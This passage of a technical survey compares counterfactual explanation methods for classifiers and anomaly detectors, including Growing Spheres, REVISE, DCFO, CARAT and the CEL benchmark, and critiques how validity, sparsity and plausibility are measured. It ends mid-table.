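Here the minimal change happens to make the input less anomalous, reducing the squared distance from 81 to 24, because a higher income fits high savings better. For an applicant at (−1, −3), the same rise in income increases the squared distance from 24 to 81. A search that ignores the data does not account for this difference.

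Inheriting an anomaly may not be a fault. The applicant at (−1, 3) does have those savings, and "earn more and keep your savings" is better advice than anything else in the table. The stronger worry is that a learned classifier has almost no training data near (1, 3), so its approval there may be an accident that the next version of the model reverses.

### Why perturbation keeps the anomaly

Growing Spheres keeps the nearest candidate that flips the prediction, and its pruning step then restores original values, including the unusual ones. DiCE's random sampler overwrites one feature at a time, so the savings stay at 3 unless the sampler happens to pick that feature.

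Some unusual inputs are also far from the decision boundary, so the search region has to grow to reach it. In the earlier example with 100 features, the best random direction went about 2.5 times as far sideways as towards the boundary. If the distance to the boundary rises from 1 to 4, the sideways movement rises from 2.5 to 10, and pruning can't always remove it. A wider region probably also contains more of the pockets that produce unjustified counterfactuals.

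How unusual an input is doesn't determine how far it is from the boundary, though. The applicants at (−1, 3) and (−1, −1) are both exactly 2 from approval.

### What an autoencoder changes before the search

REVISE and C-CHVAE start by encoding the input. With encoder $E$ and decoder $G$, the total change from the input $x$ to the counterfactual $x'$ splits into two parts:

$$x'-x=\underbrace{G(E(x))-x}_{\text{reconstruction error}}+\underbrace{x'-G(E(x))}_{\text{search}}$$

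The rough loan model reproduces the applicant at (−1, −1) exactly, so the search produces all of the change in the counterfactual. It encodes the applicant at (−1, 3) as the average of income and savings, which is 1, and decodes that to (1, 1). The lender already approves that point, so REVISE would stop before taking a step, and the whole change from (−1, 3) to (1, 1) would be reconstruction error.

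REVISE's distance term can't prevent this, because (1, 1) is the nearest point to (−1, 3) that the decoder can produce. Real autoencoders have more coordinates and make smaller errors, but their errors still tend to be largest for unusual inputs, which is the effect many anomaly detectors depend on. A developer can check for the problem by classifying the reconstruction before starting the search.

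Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, accept that the result will be more normal than the input and make this the purpose of the explanation. Their method, CLUE, explains why a classifier is uncertain. It starts from the input's code in a variational autoencoder and looks for a nearby example about which the classifier is more certain, by minimising

$$\mathcal H\big(y\mid G(z)\big)+d\big(G(z),x\big)$$

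where $\mathcal H$ is the classifier's uncertainty and $d$ is the distance from the original input. For an input from outside the data, CLUE returns the nearest ordinary equivalent. In one example with handwritten digits, it corrected the lower part of an ambiguous digit. A direct step in pixel space also made the classifier certain, but the image looked like noise.

Antorán and colleagues hide small changes to keep reconstruction noise out of the explanation. For tabular data, they highlight a continuous feature only if it moves by at least 15 percentile points. This rule suits ordinary inputs better than extreme ones, because a large change in an extreme value may shift its percentile only slightly. For example, the explanation would hide a cut in savings from 3 to 1.1, which is nearly two standard deviations but only a move from the 99.9th percentile to the 86th.

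They also argue that when a classifier is uncertain about an input, the user should get an explanation of the uncertainty rather than of the decision, because the decision may be wrong and may depend on chance details of training, such as the network's random starting values. This seems a sensible policy for unusual inputs in general, provided the classifier is more uncertain about inputs that are unlike its training data.

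### Rare values in fixed features

The obvious way to stop a generative method from cutting the applicant's savings is to fix them at 3. The model must then generate a realistic income for someone with savings of 3. Such people have an average income of 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a typical counterfactual is (2.7, 3). Reaching it takes an income rise of 3.7, when a rise of 2 would be enough.

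MCCE, which draws many realistic candidates and keeps a close one, could in principle find a smaller rise. But it would need many samples, because only about 3 in 1,000 people with savings of 3 have an income below 1.5. It would also have little relevant data, since only about 13 people in a dataset of 10,000 applicants have savings of 3 or more. The groups of records it draws values from would therefore have to include people with much lower savings.

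Redelmeier and colleagues report that MCCE performs almost as well when they train it on a small part of the data. This shows that MCCE needs few records overall, but it doesn't test how well the method works for people who are rare in the data. *Model-Based Counterfactual Synthesizer for Interpretation* (2021) reports that its generator, which takes fixed values as inputs, failed for uncommon values of marital status such as "Widowed". The proposed remedy, umbrella sampling, makes rare values appear more often during training, but it doesn't add real widowed people to the data.

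Methods that start from real records have a similar weakness. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), an input with few close neighbours in another class may get a poor explanation or none. Perturbation avoids this problem because it can create a counterfactual anywhere.

### Measurements with ordinary classifiers

Few studies directly measure how counterfactual methods treat unusual inputs. The two most relevant comparisons with ordinary classifiers used gradient search for the perturbation route, so they don't show how Growing Spheres or DiCE's random sampler would perform.

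In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) generated counterfactual explanations for images of handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. They judged the explanations by trust score, which is the distance from an image to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by its distance to the predicted class. A score well above 1 means the training data support the predicted label.

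They compared three methods:

- A search in the style of Wachter and colleagues gave counterfactuals with almost the same trust scores as the misclassified originals. The images had hardly changed, so the counterfactuals inherited whatever was odd about the input.
- A method guided by an autoencoder and by typical members of each class often gave blurry digits, with an average trust score of 0.977.
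- The nearest real image from another class was well supported by the training data, but it was further from the input and changed more of it.

In a separate test by Delaney and colleagues, images that the Local Outlier Factor (LOF) marked as outliers had an average trust score of 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the others. The autoencoder's counterfactuals therefore scored about as badly as outliers. Training on realistic data evidently didn't guarantee a realistic result for these inputs.

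Misclassified digits are awkward, but most are probably not far from the data. The separate test included pictures of clothing, which are far from it. The network was often about 99% sure of its answers for these, for example that a shirt was an 8. A confident prediction therefore doesn't show that an input is ordinary, and a counterfactual for that shirt would explain a decision the network should never have made.

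### The two-step method

In *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023) try to make the mixture of changes to an out-of-distribution (OOD) input readable by making them separately. They divide features into those that help tell the classes apart and those that don't. If the training data contain only red triangles and blue circles, a purple hexagon is unusual in both kinds of feature. Changing its colour gives a blue hexagon, which is less unusual but still has no recognisable class. Changing its shape then gives a blue circle.

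For tables, the procedure is as follows:

1. Convert the data to principal components, which are combinations of features that capture the main ways in which the records vary.
2. Find a small set of components that predicts the class well while the remaining components predict it badly.
3. Model each set with normal distributions fitted to the training data.
4. Change the input until the components that don't predict the class look typical, then do the same for those that do.

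A user can see from the size of each step what made the input unusual. But the method moves the input toward a typical record rather than a chosen class, so it doesn't answer the refused applicant's question by itself.

The parts of an input that matter for the class are also less separate from the rest than the hexagon suggests. In the loan data, the principal components are the sum and the difference of income and savings. The sum predicts approval much better, so the difference would count as irrelevant to the class. But making the difference typical while keeping the sum moves the applicant from (−1, 3) to about (1, 1), which is on the approval line, so this supposedly irrelevant adjustment would be enough to change the decision.

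Keshtmand and colleagues tested the method on unusual inputs from five tabular datasets. They compared it with several others, including Proto, which guides the search towards a typical member of the target class, and a gradient search based on Wachter's objective. In the table, separation is the chance that a real record looks more typical than a counterfactual, so 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable.

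| Data | Distance: two-step | Distance: gradient search | Distance: Proto | Separation: two-step | Separation: gradient search | Separation: Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 11.8 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Diabetes | 3.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Heart disease | 8.9 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Thyroid | 3.6 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Cardiotocography | 10.9 | 22.0 | 21.1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

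The gradient search gives the clearest evidence that counterfactuals can inherit an input's anomalies. On the wine data, almost every real record looked more typical than every counterfactual, even though the search had moved far from the input. On the diabetes data, the counterfactuals were almost indistinguishable from real records, so an anomalous input doesn't always lead to an anomalous result.

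Keshtmand and colleagues treat lower separation as better all the way to zero, which is hard to accept. At a value of 0.05, the counterfactual looked more typical than a real record 95% of the time, so the method had probably moved it too far into the centre of the data. The measure also favours the two-step method, because it depends on the likelihoods that this method maximises.

The case for using two steps is stronger on distance. Replacing them with a single step that treated all components together raised the distance on every dataset, from 3.6 to 10.6 on thyroid and from 10.9 to 19.5 on cardiotocography. Most of the movement came from the components that predict the class. On the wine data, the first step alone moved the input by only 2.7. The method suits small tables because it has to compare many possible sets of components.

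### When the target class is "normal"

An anomaly detector flags unusual inputs, so every input that needs an explanation is anomalous and the target class is always "normal". Suppose the lender has a detector that flags anyone further from the average than 95% of the population. For the applicant at (−1, 3), the nearest point it accepts is (0.36, 1.38). Both features change, and this time both changes are relevant because the detector uses both features. The lender's classifier would still refuse the applicant after these changes, so becoming typical doesn't guarantee approval.

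For an anomaly detector, validity and plausibility nearly coincide. A counterfactual is valid if the detector classifies it as normal, and plausible to the extent that the detector is right. But a minimal-change search still stops at the edge of what the detector classifies as normal.

### DCFO: perturbation for the Local Outlier Factor

Moving a point slightly can change its nearest neighbours and make its LOF score jump, so an ordinary gradient search fails. *DCFO* (Amico, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) solves this by dividing the space into regions. Moving the point within a region changes neither its nearest neighbours nor theirs, so the score changes smoothly.

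DCFO never maps all the regions. It works through them as needed:

1. Take the neighbour lists at the outlier's position and assume that they apply everywhere.
2. Use gradients to find the nearest point whose score, under that assumption, is no higher than the threshold.
3. Look up the real neighbours of that point. If the lists match, return the point.
4. If they don't match, repeat the search from there with the new lists. If the search has already started from that region, try another region that it passed through.

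In a two-dimensional example, the outlier had a score of 1.89 and the threshold was 1.10. The first search ended in a different region with a score of 1.11, and the second reached 1.10, so the counterfactual is only just normal. Amico and colleagues suggest a stricter limit for users who want a more plausible result, such as 1.25 when the detector's threshold is 1.5, but they don't test how much this helps in their main comparisons.

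DCFO found a valid counterfactual for every outlier in tests on 50 public datasets with between 2 and 124 features. Average validity was 84% for Baycon, a general-purpose method that chooses its queries with a statistical model, and 38% for EACE, a genetic search designed for anomalies. DCFO's counterfactuals were also closer to the original outliers. On a diabetes dataset, the average distance was 0.29, against 0.47 for Baycon and 1.7 for EACE. With a random selection of up to half the features held fixed, DCFO's validity fell to 87% and Baycon's to 73%.

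Moving the outlier onto the nearest normal record worked in only 88% of cases. The move can fail even though the record was normal, because LOF is a relative measure and moving a point changes the density around its new position. In an example with ten points, the shared position scored 1.56 after the move, just above the threshold of 1.5.

Two well-known methods, DiCE's gradient search and FACE, found no valid counterfactuals. The gradient search failed because the score has jumps. FACE looks for a path through dense regions from the input to the target class, and it failed partly because outliers are isolated and often have no such path.

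DCFO belongs to the perturbation route, although its search is not random. It has no generative model and gets all its information about the data from the detector it explains.

### CARAT: replacing entries that don't fit

Distance means little when every feature is a category, such as a port or a product code. *Framing Algorithmic Recourse for Anomaly Detection* (Datta, Chen and Ramakrishnan, 2022) introduces CARAT for such shipping records. A transformer first learns to restore missing or altered entries from the rest of a record. A second network then estimates how likely each entry is, given the others. CARAT changes the entries whose estimated probability is below one half, or the least likely entry if none is that low.

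CARAT keeps the entries that already fit and replaces the others. It picks replacements that are close to the kept entries on a learned map of which ports, companies and products tend to occur together. It then tries all combinations of these replacements, scores them with the anomaly detector and returns the least anomalous as counterfactuals.

In one example, the detector flagged a shipment of a type of steel that neither the buyer nor the seller had traded before. CARAT changed only the product code, mostly to similar steel products. Datta and colleagues suggest that a trading company could use such results to avoid looking fraudulent. A smuggler could do the same, which is a good reason to limit who can see the results.

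The tests used five sets of import and export records with five to eight features each. Datta and colleagues created anomalies by altering entries in real records, so they knew which entries were wrong. CARAT was right about whether to change an entry 92% to 98% of the time. A method that tried every possible replacement for a single entry was right 57% to 86% of the time, partly because changing a correct entry can also make a record look less anomalous.

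They also ran a version that changed the same entries as CARAT but filled them with random values. This is close to a direct comparison of random perturbation with a learned model:

| Data | Less anomalous than the original: random values | Less anomalous than the original: CARAT |
|---|---|---|
| US imports 1 | 74% | 98% |
| US imports 2 | 74% | 97% |
| US imports 3 | 76% | 97% |
| Colombian exports | 56% | 84% |
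| Ecuadorian exports | 59% | 87% |

Some of the gain may come from CARAT's final selection of the least anomalous candidates. The measure is also lenient, because a counterfactual counts as a success if it ranks as less anomalous than the original, even if the detector would still flag it.

Datta and colleagues report much weaker results for anomalies that a detector had found in the test records, with success rates of 46% to 72% using the same detector as in the main tests. The transformer learned to repair records with one or two wrong entries in an otherwise normal context. Artificially altered records fit that pattern, but a naturally unusual shipment may have no entry that is clearly wrong.

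### Image detectors and generated normal versions

In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2026) train a generator to turn an anomalous image into one that the detector classifies as normal. The generator takes the image, a desired anomaly score and a number that selects one of several kinds of change. The training objective rewards images that a second network classifies as real, that receive the desired score and that can be changed back into the original. Another network must identify which kind of change the generator made, which keeps the alternatives distinct.

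Generating several counterfactuals is useful when an input is anomalous for more than one reason. In one test, the normal images were cyan digits of any shape and the digit 1 in any colour. The method turned an anomalous digit into a 1 of the same colour, or kept its shape and made it cyan. Either change alone was enough to make the digit normal, and a single counterfactual would have shown only one of them.

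For detailed photographs, the method first edits the image with a diffusion model, using the name of the normal class as a text prompt, such as "zebra" if zebras are normal. Much of the change may therefore come from the prompt, before the detector has any influence. Similarly, an autoencoder's reconstruction changes an unusual loan application before the search begins.

The table shows results for tests with one normal class. Separation is the detector's ability to tell counterfactuals from normal images, and 50% means it can't. Relative distance is how far the counterfactuals as a group are from normal images, and 100% means they are as far away as the original anomalies were. Both detectors learned from normal images and a large collection of unrelated images.

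| Images | Detector | Separation | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | BCE | 72% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | BCE | 48% | 116% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | HSC | 50% | 300% |
| ImageNet, similar classes | BCE | 69% | 85% |

For the HSC detector on CIFAR-10, a generative method produced counterfactuals that were valid, in that they passed as normal, but were three times as far from normal images as the original anomalies. When ships were the normal class, the method often changed the background and left the object largely unchanged, which suggests that the detector was mainly responding to the background.

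Liznerski and colleagues also analysed an idealised version of the training mathematically. In this version, the generator reproduces the distribution of the training images if it isn't rewarded for reaching the desired score. Adding that reward prevents this when the detector is completely certain about some of the images.

### Time series: perturbing a window or forecasting a new one

*Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Sulem, Donini and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to comparing the two routes on the same anomalous inputs. Each input is a short anomalous stretch of a series, such as a sudden spike, and the normal values before it. The paper's gradient method, ICE, alters the anomalous stretch until the detector no longer flags it, while penalizing large changes and roughness. Its generative alternative trains a forecasting model, draws possible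 continuations of the earlier values and keeps those that the detector doesn't flag.

They tested both on 367 series from Yahoo with two neural detectors, NCAD and USAD. Lower is closer in both distance columns:

| Detector and method | Distance from the anomalous stretch | Distance from the typical forecast | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCAD, gradient | 1.54 | 0.78 | 17% of anomalies |
| NCAD, forecasts | 6.06 | 0.27 | 57% of samples |
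| USAD, gradient | 6.66 | 2.68 | 26% of anomalies |
| USAD, forecasts | 14.48 | 0.48 | 65% of samples |

The gradient method's results stayed closer to the anomaly, while the forecasts stayed closer to normal behaviour. The forecasting model never receives the anomalous stretch, so its forecasts can't carry over features of the anomaly. For the same reason, they can't show the smallest change that would make the input normal, and two very different anomalies after the same history would get the same set of forecasts before filtering.

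The measure of plausibility favours the forecasts because Sulem and colleagues take the typical forecast from the same model that generates them. The failure rates aren't comparable either, because a rejected forecast can be replaced by drawing another, while a failed gradient search leaves the user without an explanation.

In *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025) study a detector that flags any window of sensor readings that its autoencoder reconstructs badly. The simplest counterfactual is then the reconstruction itself. They compare it with a gradient search over all signals and with their own method, which changes only the signals with persistently large reconstruction errors. The data come from a water-pump test rig with 8 signals and a truck with 11.

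| Data | Method | Valid | Share of signals changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 0.246 |
| Pump | Gradient search, all signals | 72% | 100% | 0.214 |
| Pump | Gradient search, selected signals | 67% | 16% | 0.150 |
| Truck | Reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 0.140 |
| Truck | Gradient search, all signals | 93% | 99% | 0.200 |
| Truck | Gradient search, selected signals | 99% | 17% | 0.156 |

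The reconstruction passes the detector every time, but it changes every signal, including the healthy ones, so it does little to help an engineer find a faulty part. Selecting signals first avoids the unnecessary changes and keeps most of the benefit of the data model. This method perturbs the original readings and uses the autoencoder inside the detector as its model of normal readings.

In one fault on the truck, a sensor that normally moves in step with another went flat. The counterfactual changed only the flat signal and restored its correlation with the other to a typical value of 0.93, close to the normal 0.99. The changed signal pointed to the broken sensor, and the restored correlation showed why the detector had raised the alarm.

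However, a valid counterfactual doesn't confirm that anything was wrong. Of the 4,361 windows the detector flagged in the pump data, 1,573 were false alarms. Srinivasan and colleagues found valid counterfactuals for 68% of these false alarms, the same rate as for real faults.

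## What validity, sparsity and plausibility measures show

Minimal-change methods usually score better on sparsity and distance, and generative methods on plausibility. Some of that difference is real, but some of it comes from how researchers calculate the scores.

### Validity and the cases it leaves out

For $n$ factual instances with counterfactuals $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$ and a target class $y'$, validity is

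$$\text{validity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i)=y'\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the classifier $f$ puts the counterfactual in the target class and 0 if it doesn't. For Growing Spheres and C-CHVAE, which test every candidate, validity only measures how often the search finds something. For FlowCF, which returns its result untested, it also measures how often the result is wrong.

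Validity scores depend on small differences in how validity is defined. Some researchers allow several attempts and count a success if any of them is valid. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance, validity is 30% with one attempt and 97% with ten. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) describes validity as reaching the target class, but its formula counts any change of class. With more than two classes, a 7 that should have become a 9 but became a 1 would count as valid.

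Researchers usually calculate the other measures over valid counterfactuals only, because the distance to an example that didn't flip the decision means little. A method can therefore score better by failing on hard cases. Suppose half the refused applicants are 0.2 from approval and half are 3 away. A method that succeeds only for the near half has an average distance of 0.2, while a method that finds the nearest counterfactual for everyone averages 1.6.

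Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's test of FlowCF against six earlier methods probably had this problem. On credit-card default data, the average distance was 0.23 for REVISE and 0.51 for C-CHVAE. But REVISE flipped only 22% of the 1,000 decisions and C-CHVAE flipped 90%, so the two averages cover different groups of people. *CONFEX* (2025), which also excludes invalid examples, flags any method with a validity below 90%, but this doesn't correct the averages. A fairer comparison would use only the people for whom every method succeeded and report each method's failure rate alongside it.

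### Sparsity and distance

With $D$ features, the share changed and the average distance are

$$\text{share changed}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\mathbf{1}\big[x_j\neq x'_j\big],\qquad \text{distance}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{s_j}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$. For the loan applicant at (−1, −1), the minimal-change counterfactual (1, −1) scores 0.5 and 1, and the realistic one (1, 1) scores 1 and 2. Both measures favour minimal-change methods, since these are the quantities that such methods try to minimise.

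Papers differ on whether a higher sparsity score is better or worse. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) defines sparsity in one of its two protocols as the share of features that stay the same, so higher is better. A score of 0.9 is therefore good under this definition but bad in papers where lower is better.

Exact equality is also a strict test for numerical features, because a decoder rebuilds every value and 0.9998 counts as a change from 1. In Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's tests on six datasets, the earlier methods, including Wachter's gradient search and the generative methods REVISE and C-CHVAE, changed between 89% and 100% of the numerical features on average. FlowCF, which has a gate for switching changes off, changed 29%. An exact count therefore mainly measures whether a method can leave a number unchanged, regardless of whether it uses gradient search or a generative model. Counting only changes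 above a small tolerance is more informative, provided the paper states the tolerance.

The distances from the same tests don't show a clear split by route either. FlowCF had the lowest average, 0.23, while C-CHVAE averaged 0.76 and DiCE 0.96. On the Adult census data, DiCE's distance was almost four times C-CHVAE's (2.64 against 0.69), but on the credit-card data DiCE's was much smaller (0.11 against 0.51). Panagiotou and Ntoutsi report no plausibility measure, so it is unclear from their results whether FlowCF's small, sparse changes led away from the data.

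### Nearest-neighbour distance and outlier scores

The simplest plausibility measure is the average distance to the $k$ nearest training records $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(k)}$:

$$\text{closeness}(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d\big(x',x_{(i)}\big)$$

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) uses five neighbours. In a dataset of 10,000 loan applicants, the nearest record to (1, 1) would typically be about 0.01 away, and the nearest to (1, −1) about 0.4.

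This measure favours methods that return real records, which score exactly zero with $k=1$. It can also favour tiny changes. The distance from a counterfactual to the nearest record in the training data $\mathcal{D}$ obeys

$$d(x',\mathcal{D})\;\leq\; d(x,x')+d(x,\mathcal{D})$$

so a counterfactual that barely moves from an ordinary input stays close to the data, even if it is an adversarial example. Counting only neighbours from the target class removes most of this advantage.

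An outlier score turns closeness into a pass or a fail. *CONFEX* reports the Local Outlier Factor in this form, which amounts to

$$s(x')=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } \mathrm{LOF}_k(x')\leq\tau\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

for some threshold $\tau$. The average is easy to read, but a point just inside the limit gets the same mark as a typical one. This suits minimal-change methods with an outlier filter, because they tend to stop at the limit. ACE discards candidates by their LOF, so a test that uses LOF would partly repeat its own filter.

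### Density scores and circularity

A density score is the average of $\log p(x'\mid y')$ under a model of the target class. In the loan data, (1, −1) scores 9.5 lower than (1, 1), so its density is about 13,000 times lower. The score clearly favours generative methods, particularly those that move counterfactuals towards the densest region. A counterfactual at the peak of the density outscores nearly every real applicant, so above some point a higher score no longer indicates more realism. Reporting the scores of real records as well would show where that point is.

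A density-based plausibility measure is partly circular when the model that scores the counterfactual is similar to the one that generated it. PPCEF searches until its normalizing flow gives the counterfactual a high enough density. If the same flow then scores the result, the test mostly confirms that the search finished. If the flow wrongly assigns a high density to an empty gap between two clusters, the search is likely to stop there, because the gap is closer to the input than the far cluster is. The same mistake then gives the counterfactual a good score. A second flow trained on the same records may well make the same mistake. A different kind of measure, calculated on held-out records, is a better check.

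### Autoencoder scores: IM1 and IM2

IM1 and IM2 measure how well autoencoders rebuild the counterfactual. Let $A_q$ be an autoencoder trained on the target class, $A_p$ one trained on the original class, and $A$ one trained on all classes. Then

$$\mathrm{IM1}(x')=\frac{\lVert x'-A_q(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-A_p(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon},\qquad \mathrm{IM2}(x')=\frac{\lVert A_q(x')-A(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

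where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both. A low IM1 means that the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the example better than the original-class one does. A low IM2 means that the target-class autoencoder and the general one agree about it.

IM1 is a ratio of two autoencoders' errors, so it doesn't show how large the errors are. Errors of 2 and 4 give an IM1 of 0.5, and so do errors of 200 and 400, although in the second case neither autoencoder can rebuild the image. Hvilshøj and colleagues found other problems using handwritten digits. When they turned a 1 into a 7 and into a 0, the results looked about equally realistic, but the 7 got an IM1 twice as good. They suspect that images with more white pixels produce larger errors. An almost completely black image got a better IM2 than a legible 8, presumably because it contained so little to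 rebuild.

The scores also change with pixel scale. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same counterfactuals with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 0 to 1, training new autoencoders each time. Both scales gave the same ranking of methods by best IM2 score. But a generative method's score on the 0 to 1 scale was nearly three times as bad as a much weaker method's on the −0.5 to 0.5 scale, so comparing figures from papers that use different scales could reverse the ranking.

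IM1 tends to give better scores to methods that use autoencoders, which is the same circularity as with densities. *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) compared five image methods, including Proto, whose objective contains an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The researchers who proposed Proto also introduced IM1. On handwritten digits, Proto had the best IM1 of the five, 1.08 against 1.60 for the next best. Yet its images had the lowest structural similarity to real images of the target class (0.14, against 0.50 to 0.57 for the others) and the most broken-up pixel patterns.

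Across all five methods, IM1 was almost unrelated to structural similarity. The rank correlation was 0.014 for nearly 23,000 digit counterfactuals and −0.066 for over 12,000 small photographs. If both measured the same thing, the correlation would be close to −1, because lower IM1 and higher similarity are better.

### Realistic examples unrelated to the input

Suppose a method gives every refused applicant the same counterfactual, the average approved person at about (1.53, 1.37). This counterfactual is always valid and passes all four kinds of plausibility test. But someone at (0.9, 0.8), who missed approval by 0.1, would be told to raise their income by 0.63 and their savings by 0.57.

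Plausibility measures can't detect this because they don't take the input into account. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of realism for generated images, compares two sets of images rather than individual counterfactuals, using the averages and covariances of features that a neural network extracts from each set. Hvilshøj and colleagues point out that a good image generator could score well on FID while ignoring its inputs completely.

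They propose the Label Variation Score for images that carry several labels, such as "smiling" and "wearing makeup". For each label $l$, they train a separate classifier $o_l$ and calculate

$$\mathrm{LVS}_l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big[o_l(x_i)\,\Vert\,o_l(x'_i)\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two predictions are identical. If the counterfactual only adds makeup, the score should be high for makeup and low for smiling. A random realistic face with makeup would change both. The score can't detect changes in anything that has no label, such as the background.

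Distance does depend on the input, but it mixes the method's waste with the difficulty of the case. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, separate the two with what they call excess distance:

$$\text{excess distance}=d(x,x')-d(x,x^*)$$

where $x^*$ is the nearest valid counterfactual. For the applicant at (0.9, 0.8), the average approved person is 0.85 away in a straight line and $x^*$ is 0.1 away, so the excess is 0.75. Finding $x^*$ for certain requires a dataset small enough to test every possible record. For larger ones, the closest valid counterfactual found by any of the methods would be a reasonable substitute.

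### The early demonstration on images

In 2021, Hvilshøj and colleagues compared a gradient search in the style of Wachter, Proto, and a generative method based on an invertible neural network. They measured distance by adding the Manhattan and straight-line distances between images. They also trained a second classifier and defined the oracle score as how often it agreed with the first about a counterfactual. An adversarial change usually exploits quirks of one model, so a second model should often disagree with the first.

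| Images | Method | Distance | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gradient search | 16 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 73% |
| MNIST digits | Proto | 43 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 38% |
| MNIST digits | Generative | 99 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 93% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Gradient search | 147 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 83% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Proto | 344 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 33% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Generative | 684 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 90% |

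On the digits, the gradient search changed the images about a sixth as much as the generative method did, so it scored much better on distance, but many of its images still looked like the original digit. In one example, a 7 that had supposedly become a 9 was still recognisably a 7, and its distance from the original was about a tenth of that of a convincing 9.

On the faces, the three methods had similar IM1 and IM2 scores, and the small differences favoured the gradient search. The generative faces scored as more realistic on FID (98 against 206, where lower is better), which matched what people could see. On the digits, though, FID favoured the gradient search (50 against 91). None of the three realism measures ranked the methods correctly on both datasets.

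The oracle score did better, but it depends on the second classifier. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the same digits and trained a new second classifier, agreement with the gradient search fell from 73% to 48%, while agreement with the generative method fell only from 93% to 92%. This fits the idea that small changes depend on the details of one model. It also means a single oracle score for a minimal-change method is unreliable.

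The generative method explained the decisions of its own invertible network, while the other two explained an ordinary convolutional network. Some of the gap may come from the difference between the networks, as Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge. All the scores in the table are also limited to valid counterfactuals.

Generative methods don't always need larger changes. In an artificial version of MNIST, a few coloured pixels in the top left corner, not the digit, determined the label. On this dataset, the generative method had an average distance of 6.8 and a validity of 100%, compared with 11.6 and 68% for the gradient search. The generative method changed only the corner pixels, while the gradient search also altered the digit.

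### The CEL benchmark

The CEL benchmark (Furman et al., July 2026) is the broadest comparison on tabular data, with 14 methods and 18 datasets. All the methods were tested on the same classifiers and data splits, so differences in set-up are less likely to explain the results than when the results come from separate papers.

No method was best overall. Among those that explain individual decisions, DiCE changed the smallest share of features, and CADEX, a gradient method adapted from adversarial attacks, produced the counterfactuals closest to the original inputs. C-CHVAE and PPCEF produced counterfactuals in the densest regions of the data, with near-perfect validity, while those from DiCE and CADEX more often fell in regions with less data. This broadly matches the expected difference between minimal-change and generative methods.

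The density result is stronger evidence for C-CHVAE than for PPCEF. Furman and colleagues scored plausibility with a masked autoregressive flow, a type of normalizing flow, and used the same type of model for the methods that need a density estimate. PPCEF is one of those methods, so its score is partly circular. C-CHVAE uses an autoencoder and still scored well. Furman and colleagues also credit SACE, their version of Keane and Smyth's method of reusing real cases, with the strongest "manifold adherence", a term they use elsewhere for a low LOF. The method that did best on LOF thus seems to differ from the one that did best on density.

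DiCE's result is weak evidence about random search. The CEL documentation page *DICE* shows that the library runs DiCE with its gradient setting and then undoes small changes. In the DiCE source code published by InterpretML, that setting selects a gradient-based version, and the random sampler is a separate option. C-CHVAE searches at random, but in latent space. The main comparison therefore includes no purely random search over the original features.

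A random search for the smallest change should also produce counterfactuals with low densities, because its objective doesn't include density either. The distances should be larger, since random search tends to overshoot. CEL didn't test how sparse the counterfactuals from DiCE's random sampler are.

The documented code gives two more reasons to doubt the figures for DiCE. The code drops anyone for whom DiCE finds no counterfactual, so validity must be read alongside coverage, which CEL reports separately. One function in the code also passes only the first five records to DiCE, so if the benchmark used that function, DiCE's ranking is based on very few people.

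A benchmark can't show whether the trade-off between plausibility and small changes is unavoidable, because the methods it compares differ in many other ways. *CounterFlowNet* gives better evidence by adjusting the weights within one method. Reducing the weight on plausibility made the counterfactuals closer and sparser but less plausible. Reducing the weight on distance made them worse on all three measures, so staying near a real input evidently helps plausibility too, up to a point.

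### Network intrusion data

Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, explained why a neural network had classified network traffic as an attack. They compared DiCE, their own diffusion model and VCNet, which trains a variational autoencoder together with the classifier, among other methods. The last column is the logarithm of the LOF, so 0 is an ordinary point and higher is more anomalous:

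| Data | Method | Features changed | Inputs with a valid counterfactual | Log LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | DiCE | 33.2 of 34 | 99% | 6.82 |
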